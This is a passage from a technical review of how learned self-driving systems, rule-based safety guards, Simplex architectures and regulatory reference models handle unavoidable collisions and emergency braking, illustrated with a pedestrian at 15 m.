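Cercola and colleagues also let the model drive in a simulator built from real recordings, where a later plan could brake harder and make up for an earlier bad one. They made the vehicle in front stop, and in 24 scenes the car had to brake to avoid hitting it. The model slowed the car by about 7 km/h compared with a run in which the other vehicle kept moving, but the car still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes.

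They then checked whether the model could produce a suitable braking trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory in small steps. At each step, they pushed the trajectory back if it went beyond a safe stopping point, without changing the model itself. When they supplied the other vehicle's exact position, the car hit it in none of the 24 scenes. However, the correction was stronger than necessary, typically leaving the car 18 m clear, and a real car never has exact positions. When they estimated the positions from the model's own image data, the method worked at new sites in one simulator but not in another. After they adapted it to the second simulator, it still had trouble distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a moving one.

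In that set-up, the model also took 2.3 s to compute each plan, longer than the roughly 1.5 s before the impact in option A.

### Teaching a model to brake

More training on ordinary driving can make a model worse in emergencies. ReCogDrive's developers released a version from each of its three training stages, and the score for ordinary driving rose from 84 out of 100 for the first version to 91 for the last. In tests below 20 km/h with a stationary car 2 seconds ahead, seeing the car raised the share of safe plans by 10.4 percentage points for the first version but only 3.3 for the last.

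The last of those stages uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out many trajectories and training makes the ones with a high reward more likely. *ReactBench-AD* found that adding emergencies at this stage would teach the model very little, because the training method compares trajectories within a group and the model learns nothing if they all get the same reward. Even with 32 trajectories in a group, only 1.3 per cent of groups contained a safe one that training would have reinforced. With a stationary car ahead, every trajectory in every group got the same reward, although a reward that depended on impact speed could still have distinguished between them.

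The researchers instead wrote the correct answer themselves. For each edited training scene, they made a target trajectory that follows the recorded path and brakes at

a = min( v₀² / (2Δs), 8 m/s² )

where v₀ is the car's speed and Δs is the distance to a point 1 m short of the object. If the car cannot stop in time, the target still brakes at 8 m/s², so the model also learns to soften collisions that it cannot prevent. A third of the training examples had a hazard in the car's path. Another third had the same kinds of object beside the path, so that the model would not learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in. The rest were ordinary recordings.

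This short training raised ReCogDrive's gain in safe plans from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, averaged over all objects and distances. When both plans still collided, seeing the object reduced the contact speed by 9.9 km/h, up from 0.3 km/h before the training. The score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0, mainly because the car made slightly less progress.

Retraining may have harmed ordinary driving more than the scores show. In 0.9 per cent of the unedited scenes, the retrained model planned to travel at least a fifth less distance than before, and because a car drives through ordinary scenes all day, even this small share could add up. The scoring also doesn't count being hit from behind as the car's fault, so a model that braked needlessly in front of another driver would lose few points.

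The formula for the target also assumes that the brakes work instantly. For the pedestrian at 15 m, it gives 6.9 m/s². If the brakes took 0.3 s to respond, a car braking at that rate would hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h, compared with 16 km/h if it braked at the full 8 m/s². Frequent replanning would correct most of this error, because the formula would require the full 8 m/s² by the time the brakes responded.

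### Safety estimates when every outcome is a collision

In *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a learned *critic* estimates the collision risk of each movement the planner proposes, so that unsafe ones can be corrected. Correction is impossible when a collision is only one step away, so the critic has to learn from simulated drives to detect danger earlier. The reward for a drive is the progress made, or −1 if there is a collision, whatever the impact speed. It therefore trains the planner to avoid crashes, but not to brake once a crash is certain.

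Other estimates can still rank collisions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SACA*, use a value function

V(x) = min over all controls of ( max over time of h )

where x is the car's current state and h measures how far the car intrudes into an obstacle's outline, with negative values when it is clear. V is therefore the deepest intrusion that happens if the car does the best it can. If V is negative, the car can still escape. Otherwise x is an inevitable collision state.

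Computing V exactly for a realistic model of a car takes too long, so Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it from a database of more than 31 million real-world samples. Training adjusts the network until its value for each moment roughly matches the larger of the current intrusion and its value for the next moment. They show that this procedure converges in principle, but convergence doesn't limit the network's error in situations that the samples don't cover. A negative V is therefore useful evidence that the car can escape, but doesn't guarantee it.

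V ranks unavoidable collisions by depth, which predicts injury poorly. In option A, the car ends up 1.2 m too far forward, but a swerve that clipped the pedestrian by 10 cm at nearly 50 km/h would have a much lower V.

### Rewards that include impact speed

In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) of Lund University trained a policy to reduce harm when a crash may be unavoidable. They simulated three vehicles of about 5 tonnes each, driving in a line 5 to 10 m apart at 65 to 79 km/h. The first brakes fully. The middle one starts to respond 0.5 s later and has to decide how hard to brake. It hits the vehicle in front if it brakes too gently, and the one behind hits it if it brakes too hard.

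For a collision between vehicles 1 and 2 at closing speed v, the harm to vehicle 1 is

H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × v²

and the harm to vehicle 2 is the same with the masses swapped. The lighter vehicle suffers more, but the two harms always add up to v², so the masses cancel out of the total. They still matter for what happens next, because they determine how fast each vehicle is moving after the impact.

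The policy loses reward for each collision in proportion to the square of the collision speed. It also loses some for getting too close and for jerky braking, and gets a bonus if nobody collides. If every choice leads to a collision, the policy can't get the bonus, but the penalty for a collision at 15 km/h is only a quarter of the penalty at 30 km/h, so training still favors braking well.

Wang and colleagues compared strategies for the middle vehicle in 10,000 random scenarios:

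| Strategy | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant braking rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned policy with a fallback | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Full braking did worst, partly because the middle vehicle had better brakes than the one behind it. The fallback predicts the harm from the learned policy and from the best constant braking, and uses whichever is predicted to do less. This is useful because a learned policy can do more harm than constant braking. In a separate test, a policy that had not finished training did more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9), although it caused collisions in fewer scenarios (74.7 per cent against 85.3 per cent).

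The results depend on the middle vehicle knowing by radio how hard the others can brake, and on the simulated vehicles always braking as predicted. A pedestrian sends no such message, and an oncoming driver may not react at all.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) also reports both the number and the speed of collisions. On its test routes, the new policy had 0.20 collisions per run at an average of 0.69 km/h, while an older policy had 0.13 at 4.59 km/h. The paper calls the older policy's collisions "rare but violent", although 4.59 km/h is about walking pace. The new policy had the highest success rate of the three compared, but that rate was only 50 per cent.

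Reinforcement learning can also teach a car to steer at the limits of its tyres' grip. Most of the computation happens during training, so the trained network can respond quickly. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts a policy trained to overtake race cars so that it avoids oncoming ones. Option B needs that kind of control, but a race track has no pedestrians or parked cars, so a policy trained there doesn't learn whom to steer away from.

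### A language model that picks the manoeuvre

In SACA, the value function is one input to a language model that chooses what the car should do. It has eight options: full braking, a lane change to either side with or without braking, a drift that brings the car to a stop sideways facing left or right, and no intervention. The system prepares its choice in advance:

1. When the car is 5.5 s from a collision, the software predicts three situations it could be in when only 1.3 s remain.
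2. It describes each one in text, including positions, speeds, the risk from the value function and what nearby drivers seem to intend.
3. It looks for similar cases in its memory. If one is more than 90 per cent similar, it reuses the manoeuvre. Between 70 and 90 per cent, it does so only after a safety check. Below that, the language model works out a manoeuvre with the nearest case as a guide.
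4. At 1.3 s, the car carries out the manoeuvre prepared for the situation that matches. If none does, it falls back on a rule-based emergency response.
5. Afterwards, another language model assesses the result and adds the case to the memory.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and trained it further on questions and answers from more than 50 crash cases. They tested the system with a real electric car. At a mock junction, a simulated truck came from the left while a pedestrian stood nearby. On a one-way road, obstacles blocked the lane while another vehicle merged. Each case had ten runs. They calculated the loss by multiplying the collision energy by an injury factor of 0.41 for side impacts, 0.35 for frontal ones and 0.21 for rear ones:

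| Method | Average loss, junction | Average loss, one-way road |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert drivers | 2.36 | 0.49 |
| Language model without further training | 1.85 | 1.06 |
| SACA without risk scores and predicted intentions | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SACA | 0.54 | 0.07 |

At the junction, SACA made the car drift so that the truck would hit its rear, where the injury factor is lowest. The comparison omits an ordinary emergency-braking system, which is a serious gap. On the one-way road, SACA simply braked fully, so an ordinary system might have done just as well.

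The model's reasoning at the junction, as published by Zhao and colleagues, also contains mistakes. The model calculates the time to collision as 16 ÷ 14 = 1.23 s, when the answer is 1.14 s, and then uses 1.3 s. It concludes that braking alone may not be enough. At that speed, the test car needed only 11 to 13 m to stop once its brakes took effect, and the truck was 16 m away. Braking might therefore have prevented the collision, depending on the delay before the brakes took effect and on which points the 16 m was measured between.

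The biggest limitation is the language model's response time. The model has 4.2 s to reply, but it took an average of 5.7 s at the junction (3.7 s at its fastest) and 5.3 s on the one-way road (3.5 s at its fastest). Zhao and colleagues counted only the runs in which the reply arrived in time, so the losses in the table do not measure how the system performs at typical response times.

The pedestrian at 15 m appears only 1.1 s before the car would reach them. SACA would have no manoeuvre ready, so it would use its fallback. If the fallback were full braking, the car would follow option A without input from the language model.

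### Situations unlike the training data

Retraining on edited scenes carried over to some new situations. *ReactBench-AD* tested the retrained ReCogDrive with standing animals, including a camel and a cow, though the edited scenes had contained none. The gain in safe plans was 28 percentage points, compared with 41 for familiar objects and 0.1 before retraining. In the 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle ahead, safe plans rose from 7 to 54 per cent, and the average contact speed fell from 21 to 14 km/h.

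The researchers argue that rare situations are endless but require only a few manoeuvres, so developers can train a model directly on emergency braking and rely on it to detect when to brake. The argument is convincing for braking. Such training would help with the mattress that falls off a lorry, if braking hard is the right response. If another lorry is close behind, it might be better to drive over the mattress, and none of the hazardous training examples shows a car doing that.

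A model that does well in one set of unfamiliar scenes may not do well in another, as Cercola and colleagues found when they changed simulators. Real roads differ from both simulators. Engineers also have no proof of how a neural network will respond to every possible image, although they can add explicit rules that check its output.

None of these experiments tests the choice between options A and B on real roads or in realistic images. In ReactBench-AD, the hazard is always a single object in the car's path, and the target trajectory for every hazardous training scene is to brake along the recorded route. A model trained on these targets would probably brake for the pedestrian at 15 m whether or not the left lane was empty. To teach it when to swerve, engineers would have to write a target trajectory for each such scene, and so choose between the pedestrian and the oncoming driver themselves.

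## Combining learned drivers with explicit rules

Nvidia's Alpamayo models often produce a written explanation that mentions a pedestrian and then a trajectory that doesn't slow the car enough. An explicit rule can require the car to brake, but engineers have to connect that rule to the neural network. Researchers call a method *neurosymbolic* if it combines a neural network with explicit logical rules or symbolic reasoning. The rules can correct the network's command, produce a decision that the network turns into a trajectory, or be used only in training, to supply examples.

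### Correcting the command

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, leave the trained network alone and check each command just before it reaches the car. They tested this guard on TransFuser v6, an end-to-end model that uses cameras, lidar and radar. Its command consists of two numbers, u for speed control (from 1, full throttle, to −1, full braking) and s for steering. The guard works in three stages:

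1. It reads what the network already provides, including detected objects, a map of the scene from above, radar returns and the planned path.
2. Five rules turn this information into limits. Four of them limit u, to deal with obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth limits s at higher speeds so that the car doesn't lose control in a turn.
3. If the command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the closest command that satisfies all of them.

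For pedestrians and red lights, the limit is

u ≤ (√(2ad) − v) / c

where a is an assumed braking rate, d is the remaining distance minus a buffer, v is the closing speed and c is a constant that sets how strongly the rule reacts. The square root is the highest speed from which the car could still stop. The guard cuts the result off at −1 and 1.

Suppose a is 6 m/s², the buffer is 2 m and c is 5 m/s (all invented values). For the pedestrian at 15 m, the limit on u starts at −0.28, about a quarter of full braking, and reaches −0.72 by the time the car is 10.8 m away. If the network's command were to hold speed, the guard would brake only as hard as this limit requires, because it stays as close as it can to that command. The obstacle rule has a separate emergency limit for very short gaps, which might require harder braking. Staying close to the network's command makes sense while the car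 can still stop, but once a collision is unavoidable, braking less than fully makes the impact faster.

The five limits cannot conflict. Four are upper limits on u, so a command that satisfies the strictest also satisfies the other three, and full braking always satisfies them. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues nevertheless write that "no allowed command remains" in a case where the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. They presumably mean that no command would have let the car make progress. The guard stopped the car, and the route ended in a timeout instead of a collision.

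Stopping there could be dangerous on a real road. The guard changes the steering only when it is too sharp for the speed, so a car that had begun to swerve could stop partly in the oncoming lane.

The guard makes some allowance for swerves. Its obstacle rule applies only to a corridor along the planned path, and the corridor narrows when the path clearly bends around something. If the left lane were empty, this rule would probably allow option B. But the pedestrian rule covers the area in front of the car, so it could still require hard braking mid-swerve. Since each rule limits either braking or steering, none accounts for the tire grip that braking and steering share.

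The main test used Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one presents it with objects or layouts that are unlike the training data. The cars drove each route three times, with these results on the unfamiliar versions:

| Share of routes | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
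| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helped where the network was weak but reduced clean completions where the network was already good. They fell from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent on the familiar versions and from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent on Bench2Drive, another simulated benchmark.

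The reduction in collisions is substantial, but the counts are small. Over 300 drives, pedestrian collisions fell from about 19 to 9. The scores for the network alone come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves, so some of the gap could come from differences between the runs. Their measures count collisions but not impact speed, so they don't show whether the guard reduces the severity of the collisions it fails to prevent.

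### Letting a logic solver choose the manoeuvre

A guard can only block or weaken a bad plan. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, apply the rules earlier, so that they influence which trajectory the network produces. Their system, NS-Plan, works as follows:

1. The software converts what the cameras detect into logical facts, such as an object's type, distance, speed and time to collision.
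2. A language model writes three to six suggestions for the scene. Each one contains an action (such as a lane change or an emergency stop), a target speed and the type of reason for it.
3. Clingo, a logic solver, combines the suggestions with fixed safety rules and chooses one action and one target speed. Emergency avoidance outranks precaution, which outranks legal compliance and efficiency.
4. The network receives the decision as a set of numbers that affect the shape of the trajectory and its starting speed.
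5. A simple model of the car's motion produces a basic trajectory, and the network adds a small correction.

If the suggestions are badly formed or contradict each other, the software sends them back to the language model with the error messages. This catches faulty logic, but not a well-formed rule that is wrong.

Wei and AbdAlmageed compared NS-Plan with MomAD, an earlier model whose planning and training set-up they adopted, on recorded drives from nuScenes. NS-Plan's planned trajectories overlapped another road user at 0.07 per cent of future time steps, compared with 0.09 per cent for MomAD. In scenes with turns, the rates were 0.07 per cent for NS-Plan and 0.32 per cent for MomAD. However, at one second ahead, NS-Plan had the higher collision rate across all scenes, at 0.03 per cent compared with 0.01 per cent. Wei and AbdAlmageed attribute this to the time the logical decision takes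 to affect the trajectory. This is a serious weakness in the case of the pedestrian at 15 m, whom the car would reach in 1.1 s without braking.

In a separate comparison, adding either the logic or the motion model alone to the original model raised the collision rate from 0.09 to 0.11 per cent, while adding both lowered it to 0.08 per cent. These differences are tiny, and Cercola and colleagues found that nuScenes contains hardly any emergencies.

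In simulation on Bench2Drive, NS-Plan completed 21.8 per cent of routes, compared with MomAD's 18.1 per cent. TransFuser v6 completed 99 per cent without a guard. TransFuser had lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the comparison isn't a fair test of NS-Plan's logic, but NS-Plan is clearly far from a finished driving system.

The language model takes about a second per scene. In the driving test, it ran in the background and updated its suggestions every 1.5 s. Clingo needs only 2.5 ms and made a new decision ten times a second. When the pedestrian steps out, Clingo would therefore have to rely on its fixed rules and on suggestions the language model produced before anyone was in the road.

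Even if Clingo chose an emergency stop, the network would only receive that decision as an input, and Wei and AbdAlmageed describe no final check that the trajectory brings the car to a stop. The decision also changes the planned trajectory's starting speed. A real car can't slow down instantly, so the controller might be unable to follow a trajectory that starts too far below the car's current speed.

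### Training on a planner's reasoning

Rules can also help train a network that then drives without them. Before it picks a trajectory, a rule-based planner explicitly identifies the limits that apply, generates candidates, rejects the unsafe ones and scores the rest. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded these steps in simulation and converted each record into text describing the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. They then trained a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write this reasoning followed by the planner's trajectory.

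They used three planners: one that follows the car in front, one that also changes lanes, and one that compares many candidate trajectories. For each type of scene, the training data came from the planner that drove best in it. These are the results on test scenes, where a miss is a trajectory whose error exceeds a set threshold:

| Training text | Average error over 3 s, three cameras | Misses, three cameras | Average error over 3 s, eight cameras | Misses, eight cameras |
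|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.47 m | 8.3% | 0.54 m | 10.1% |
| Short reasoning | 0.28 m | 6.9% | 0.27 m | 6.5% |
| Detailed reasoning | 0.26 m | 6.4% | 0.26 m | 6.0% |

Most of the benefit came from short reasoning, which states the planner's decisions but not how it rejected the alternatives. The choice of planner also mattered. A model that learned only from the lane-changing planner missed about 30 per cent of the time, because that planner handles many junctions and turns badly.

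These numbers measure how closely the model copies the planners, since the error is the distance from the planner's trajectory. Gao and colleagues never let the model drive, so its mistakes didn't affect the situations it faced next. They also kept only training runs that ended without a collision or a departure from the road, so the training data contained no examples of a planner limiting the harm from an unavoidable collision.

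Gao and colleagues argue that the reasoning is tied to the motion "by construction", because the same run of the planner produces both. That is true of the training examples, but on the road the network would generate both, so they could still disagree, as Alpamayo's often do. Replacing the written reasoning, as *ReactBench-AD* did with Alpamayo, would be a useful test here too. Gao and colleagues warn that readable reasoning doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, and recommend formal verification and driving tests before anyone relies on such a model for safety.

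### The Simplex architecture

An alternative is to let the learned driver control the car most of the time and have something simpler take over when necessary. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally developed this arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- The **advanced controller** normally drives. It may be a neural network that nobody can verify.
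- The **baseline controller** is simple enough to verify, but drives less well.
- The **decision module** chooses which of them controls the car.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The safety proof depends on a set R of *recoverable* states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines R as a set of safe states from which the baseline controller keeps every future state in R. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the car leaves R, so engineers commonly add a margin for how much the state could change in one time step.

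Suppose the baseline controller brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s, and the decision module checks ten times a second. At 50 km/h, the car needs 16.2 m to stop. If the advanced controller accelerated at 2 m/s² until the next check, the car would cover another 1.4 m and its stopping distance would grow by 0.4 m. The module therefore has to switch to the baseline controller when an obstacle is 18 m away. The pedestrian appears at 15 m, so the car is outside R before the module can act, and the proof no longer applies.

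R also depends on what the baseline controller can do. With the pedestrian at 15 m and the left lane empty, the car is outside R if the controller can only brake, but may still be inside R if it can also swerve. Hasuo describes an extension of RSS by de Iaco and colleagues that allows swerving as well as braking. With more ways to escape, the car can safely get closer to an obstacle before the baseline controller has to take over.

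RSS fits this architecture well. In Hasuo's account, the decision module checks the safe distances, the baseline controller carries out the proper response, and the advanced controller resumes control once the distance is safe again. The proof relies only on the decision module and the baseline controller, so it still covers a car whose advanced controller is an unverified network. The architecture also doesn't need a rule for every traffic scenario, although the network drives without this protection in scenarios that lack one.

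Switching suddenly between controllers can also cause problems. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) addresses this by mixing the two controllers' commands in proportions that change over time. This can make an ordinary handover smoother, but a mixture of two good emergency manoeuvres may be a bad one. If one controller brakes in a straight line and the other steers just enough to miss a pedestrian, a car that averages their commands will steer too little and hit the pedestrian.

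### When the planner and the safety layer disagree

Suppose the left lane is empty and the planner chooses to pass the pedestrian by braking at 6.4 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 4.8 m/s², which together use all of the available grip. A safety layer that can only brake detects the pedestrian and commands braking at 8 m/s². That leaves no grip for steering, so the car goes straight on and hits the pedestrian, whom it would have missed under the planner's maneuver.

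The Munich monitor and the obstacle rule in the August 2026 guard reduce this problem by checking only the path that the planner intends to follow. They would not react to a pedestrian whom a planned swerve clearly misses. But they rely on the car following that path. If the planner abandons a planned swerve, they may start braking too late.

If engineers let the planner overrule the safety layer, they would lose the safety proof, which holds only if the advanced controller (here, the planner) cannot prevent the baseline controller from taking over. A network that could cancel the braking might do so because it had wrongly classified the oncoming lane as empty.

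It seems best to make the planner's authority depend on whether the car is still in a recoverable state. If it is, the safety layer can prevent a collision, so it should override the planner whenever they conflict. Once the car is no longer in a recoverable state, the safety proof no longer applies, so deferring to the planner gives up no guarantee, and a planner that compares harms may do better.

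*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how to arrange controllers in layers like this. Its example uses an advanced controller and two baseline controllers with different guarantees. Each baseline controller takes over while it can still achieve its purpose. A harm-minimising planner could form a last layer, but it would not guarantee that the vehicle avoids a collision.

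The car may misjudge which situation it is in. For the pedestrian at 15 m, a tenth of a second's difference in the delay determines whether braking is enough. If the decision module wrongly predicts that braking will fail, it could choose a risky swerve over a safe stop. Engineers can limit this risk by allowing a swerve only if the safety layer has confirmed, preferably with its own sensors, that the other lane is clear. Otherwise, the car should brake.

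### What the companies describe

Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia all describe systems in which a learned model does not have sole control. These descriptions come from the companies and their executives, sometimes through press reports, and are not independent assessments.

Waymo describes its validation layer as independent but also "AI-based", so some of the checking software is itself learned. The layer may not be fully independent, however. In an earlier account of the system, Waymo said that the main model produces the structured descriptions of objects and roads that make validation possible, as well as signals for checking trajectories. If the layer relies on those descriptions, it could also miss a pedestrian whom the main model misses.

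In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued against relying on a single end-to-end system because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". The concern is reasonable, but Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument, since some of its competitors use end-to-end systems.

Mobileye gives its vision-language model a smaller role. The model interprets complicated scenes and passes guidance to the planner, but doesn't produce trajectories or control the car. A faster system handles safety-critical control under formal safety layers. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that in January 2026 Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, described a similar division between fast decisions and slower reasoning.

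Shashua also co-invented RSS. In a talk a year earlier, summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, he presented it as Mobileye's method for handling planning errors.

Nvidia runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a classical one, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*. Developers use the large Alpamayo models as teachers to make smaller models for cars. eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking* reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would run Alpamayo alongside a classical backup. The two reports are consistent if the CLA uses one of the smaller models.

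Two complete driving systems can propose different manoeuvres, so the car needs a component that chooses between them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. This evaluator may do the job of the decision module in a Simplex architecture. None of these company statements covers how a car chooses when every available trajectory leads to a collision.

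### What engineers can still prove

A rule can produce the wrong result if its input is wrong. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that their guard's corrections are safe only if the hazard information from perception is correct. Similarly, if Clingo is given a false statement that the road is clear, its conclusion can be logically valid but wrong.

Engineers can still prove that the car obeys its rules if its information about the scene is correct. The guard always makes the same correction in the same scene, and an investigator can trace that correction to a particular rule. This makes it much easier to tell after a crash whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected them but had a bad rule. Tracing an error inside an end-to-end network is much harder.

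Rules can also allow for limited measurement errors, as Hasuo mentions for RSS. In the earlier example of two cars at 72 km/h, the safe gap of 22 m would grow to about 25.4 m if the measured distance could be wrong by 1 m and the lead car's speed by 1 m/s. The proof would then cover errors up to those sizes, but not an object that the sensors missed completely.

A second detector helps if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss only one in 10,000, but if the same conditions make both fail, the figure could stay close to one in 100. The guard uses radar as a second detector, to find solid objects that the network doesn't recognise. In one test, the guard intervened when the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it. But the guard acts on whichever detector gives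 the stricter limit, so a false alarm from either can slow the car.

Softening a rule when perception is uncertain also weakens what engineers can prove. If the guard's confidence score for a red traffic light is low, it restricts the car only partly. This avoids abrupt stops for lights that aren't red, but the car may not stop for a red light that it detects poorly.

### Limits and priorities are not rankings of harm

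None of the three research systems calculates how badly a collision would injure anyone. The guard applies the strictest limit, regardless of who is in danger. NS-Plan ranks the reasons for an action, not the outcomes. If one emergency suggestion is to stop and another is to steer left, its published order of priority doesn't determine which is better. The model that Gao and colleagues trained may learn its teachers' preferences between safe trajectories, but it has no examples that show which collision is worse.

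Engineers could design the guard to keep choosing the command closest to the network's while a collision is avoidable, and to choose the command with the least expected harm if a collision becomes unavoidable. But the harm depends on what the car and everyone else do over the next second or two, and a single command doesn't determine that. The guard would have to become a harm-minimising planner, which would make it much harder to verify.

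## How rare emergencies are tested and how a collision is judged avoidable

The most direct way to find out how well a self-driving car handles emergencies would be to drive it and count the casualties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they assume that society will accept self-driving cars only if they are a thousand times safer, with one per billion hours. They calculated that testing for this rate would require driving 30 billion miles, or a billion hours at an average of 30 mph (48 km/h). A fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night would need 38 years to cover that distance.

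Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would not be enough. A car whose true rate is exactly one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37 per cent chance of achieving this, and a car three times as dangerous has a 5 per cent chance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car meets the target, engineers would need about 90 billion miles without a death. If they then changed a single line of the planning software, they would have to start again, because the change might have introduced a new failure.

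Other estimates are lower but still far more than a test programme could drive. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a German calculation that a car would have to drive 6.62 billion km to prove that it was about twice as good as human drivers at avoiding fatal accidents. Comparing it only with careful drivers would take even longer.

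The miles also have to be difficult, because a company can collect any number of miles on empty roads. Instead of accidents, some developers count *disengagements*, when a human safety driver has to take over, because these happen much more often. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

### Weaker claims that data can support

The argument is sound, but it depends on a very demanding target. If the car only has to match human drivers, the same calculation reduces the required driving from a billion hours to a million, or 30 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about seven fatal accidents at the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume. A comparison is therefore now possible, though it is rough because the software has changed and the company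 chose the cities.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so counting them shows sooner whether a self-driving car is safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles (an invented figure). Over 20 million miles they would have about 20, and a self-driving car that had only 10 would very probably be safer. However, these totals are a poor measure of how a car handles unavoidable collisions, because such collisions are a small share of all crashes and a car could handle them badly without changing its total much.

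Simulation can produce as many emergencies as engineers want, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose engineers have checked a simulator against real roads, and it predicts the accident rate of their current planner almost perfectly. They then write a new planner, which very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The old planner never did this, so nobody had a reason to model how people would react to it, and the new planner passes its tests in simulation.

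This is a strong objection to using a simulator to prove a rate of one in a billion. It matters less for a comparison that doesn't depend on other people's reactions. If the car brakes in a straight line for the pedestrian at 15 m, a simulator can predict an impact at 16 km/h from little more than the delay and the grip. To assess the swerve, it also has to predict what the oncoming driver will do.

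Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on recorded data to test perception. They claim that about 100,000 hours can be enough if independent sensor systems check each other. If each of two systems makes a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that a single system errs no more than once in 32,000 hours takes about 95,000 hours without an error. The calculation no longer works if fog or darkness makes both systems fail together.

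### Replaying real crashes

Engineers can also reconstruct a real crash or near-crash and put different software, or a model of a human driver, in one of the vehicles. Wang and colleagues list this as the simplest of four kinds of simulation. In the other three, engineers vary the starting conditions of the real cases, pick a few representative cases, or generate many cases from the statistics of real traffic.

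A simulated replay keeps the details of a real event, but other road users usually just repeat their recorded movements. If the self-driving car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it, although the real driver behind would have reacted. Generated cases need models of the surrounding drivers, so they are only as realistic as those models.

Replaying human crashes is a good test of whether software would have avoided them, but it leaves out drives in which a human did well and the software would have crashed. Good results therefore can't establish that the software would have fewer crashes overall.

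### Models of an attentive driver

In many emergencies nobody could have avoided the collision, so engineers need a way to decide which collisions should count against the car. Regulators use a *reference driver model*, a mathematical model of an attentive human driver. If this simulated driver avoids the collision, the self-driving car should too.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane on a motorway. The text from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, classifies cases as preventable or unpreventable in three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle in front changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. A case is *preventable* if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" avoids the collision, and *unpreventable* otherwise. UNECE expects automated cars to avoid some of the unpreventable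 collisions as well.

The regulation offers two models, and neither can steer:

- **Performance model 1** notices a cut-in when the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, then builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 s. It brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 s. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers set the values from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers.
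- **Performance model 2**, known as the *fuzzy safety model*, predicts whether the two vehicles' paths will cross, and can react as soon as the other vehicle starts to move sideways. It responds after 0.75 s and brakes harder as the danger grows.

The fuzzy model calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. P measures whether the car could still stop safely if the other vehicle braked at 7 m/s². C measures whether it can slow to the other vehicle's current speed before hitting it. Each score is 0 if comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, 1 if even the model's maximum of 6 m/s² would not, and in between otherwise. The braking rate in m/s² is

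b = 4P if C = 0, and b = 4 + 2C if C > 0

so a distant threat leads to gentle braking and an imminent one to braking at 6 m/s².

Researchers also use RSS as a reference model, in which a simulated car brakes as soon as its lengthways and sideways distances are both shorter than the safe minimum. Engineers or regulators choose the car's response time and braking rate.

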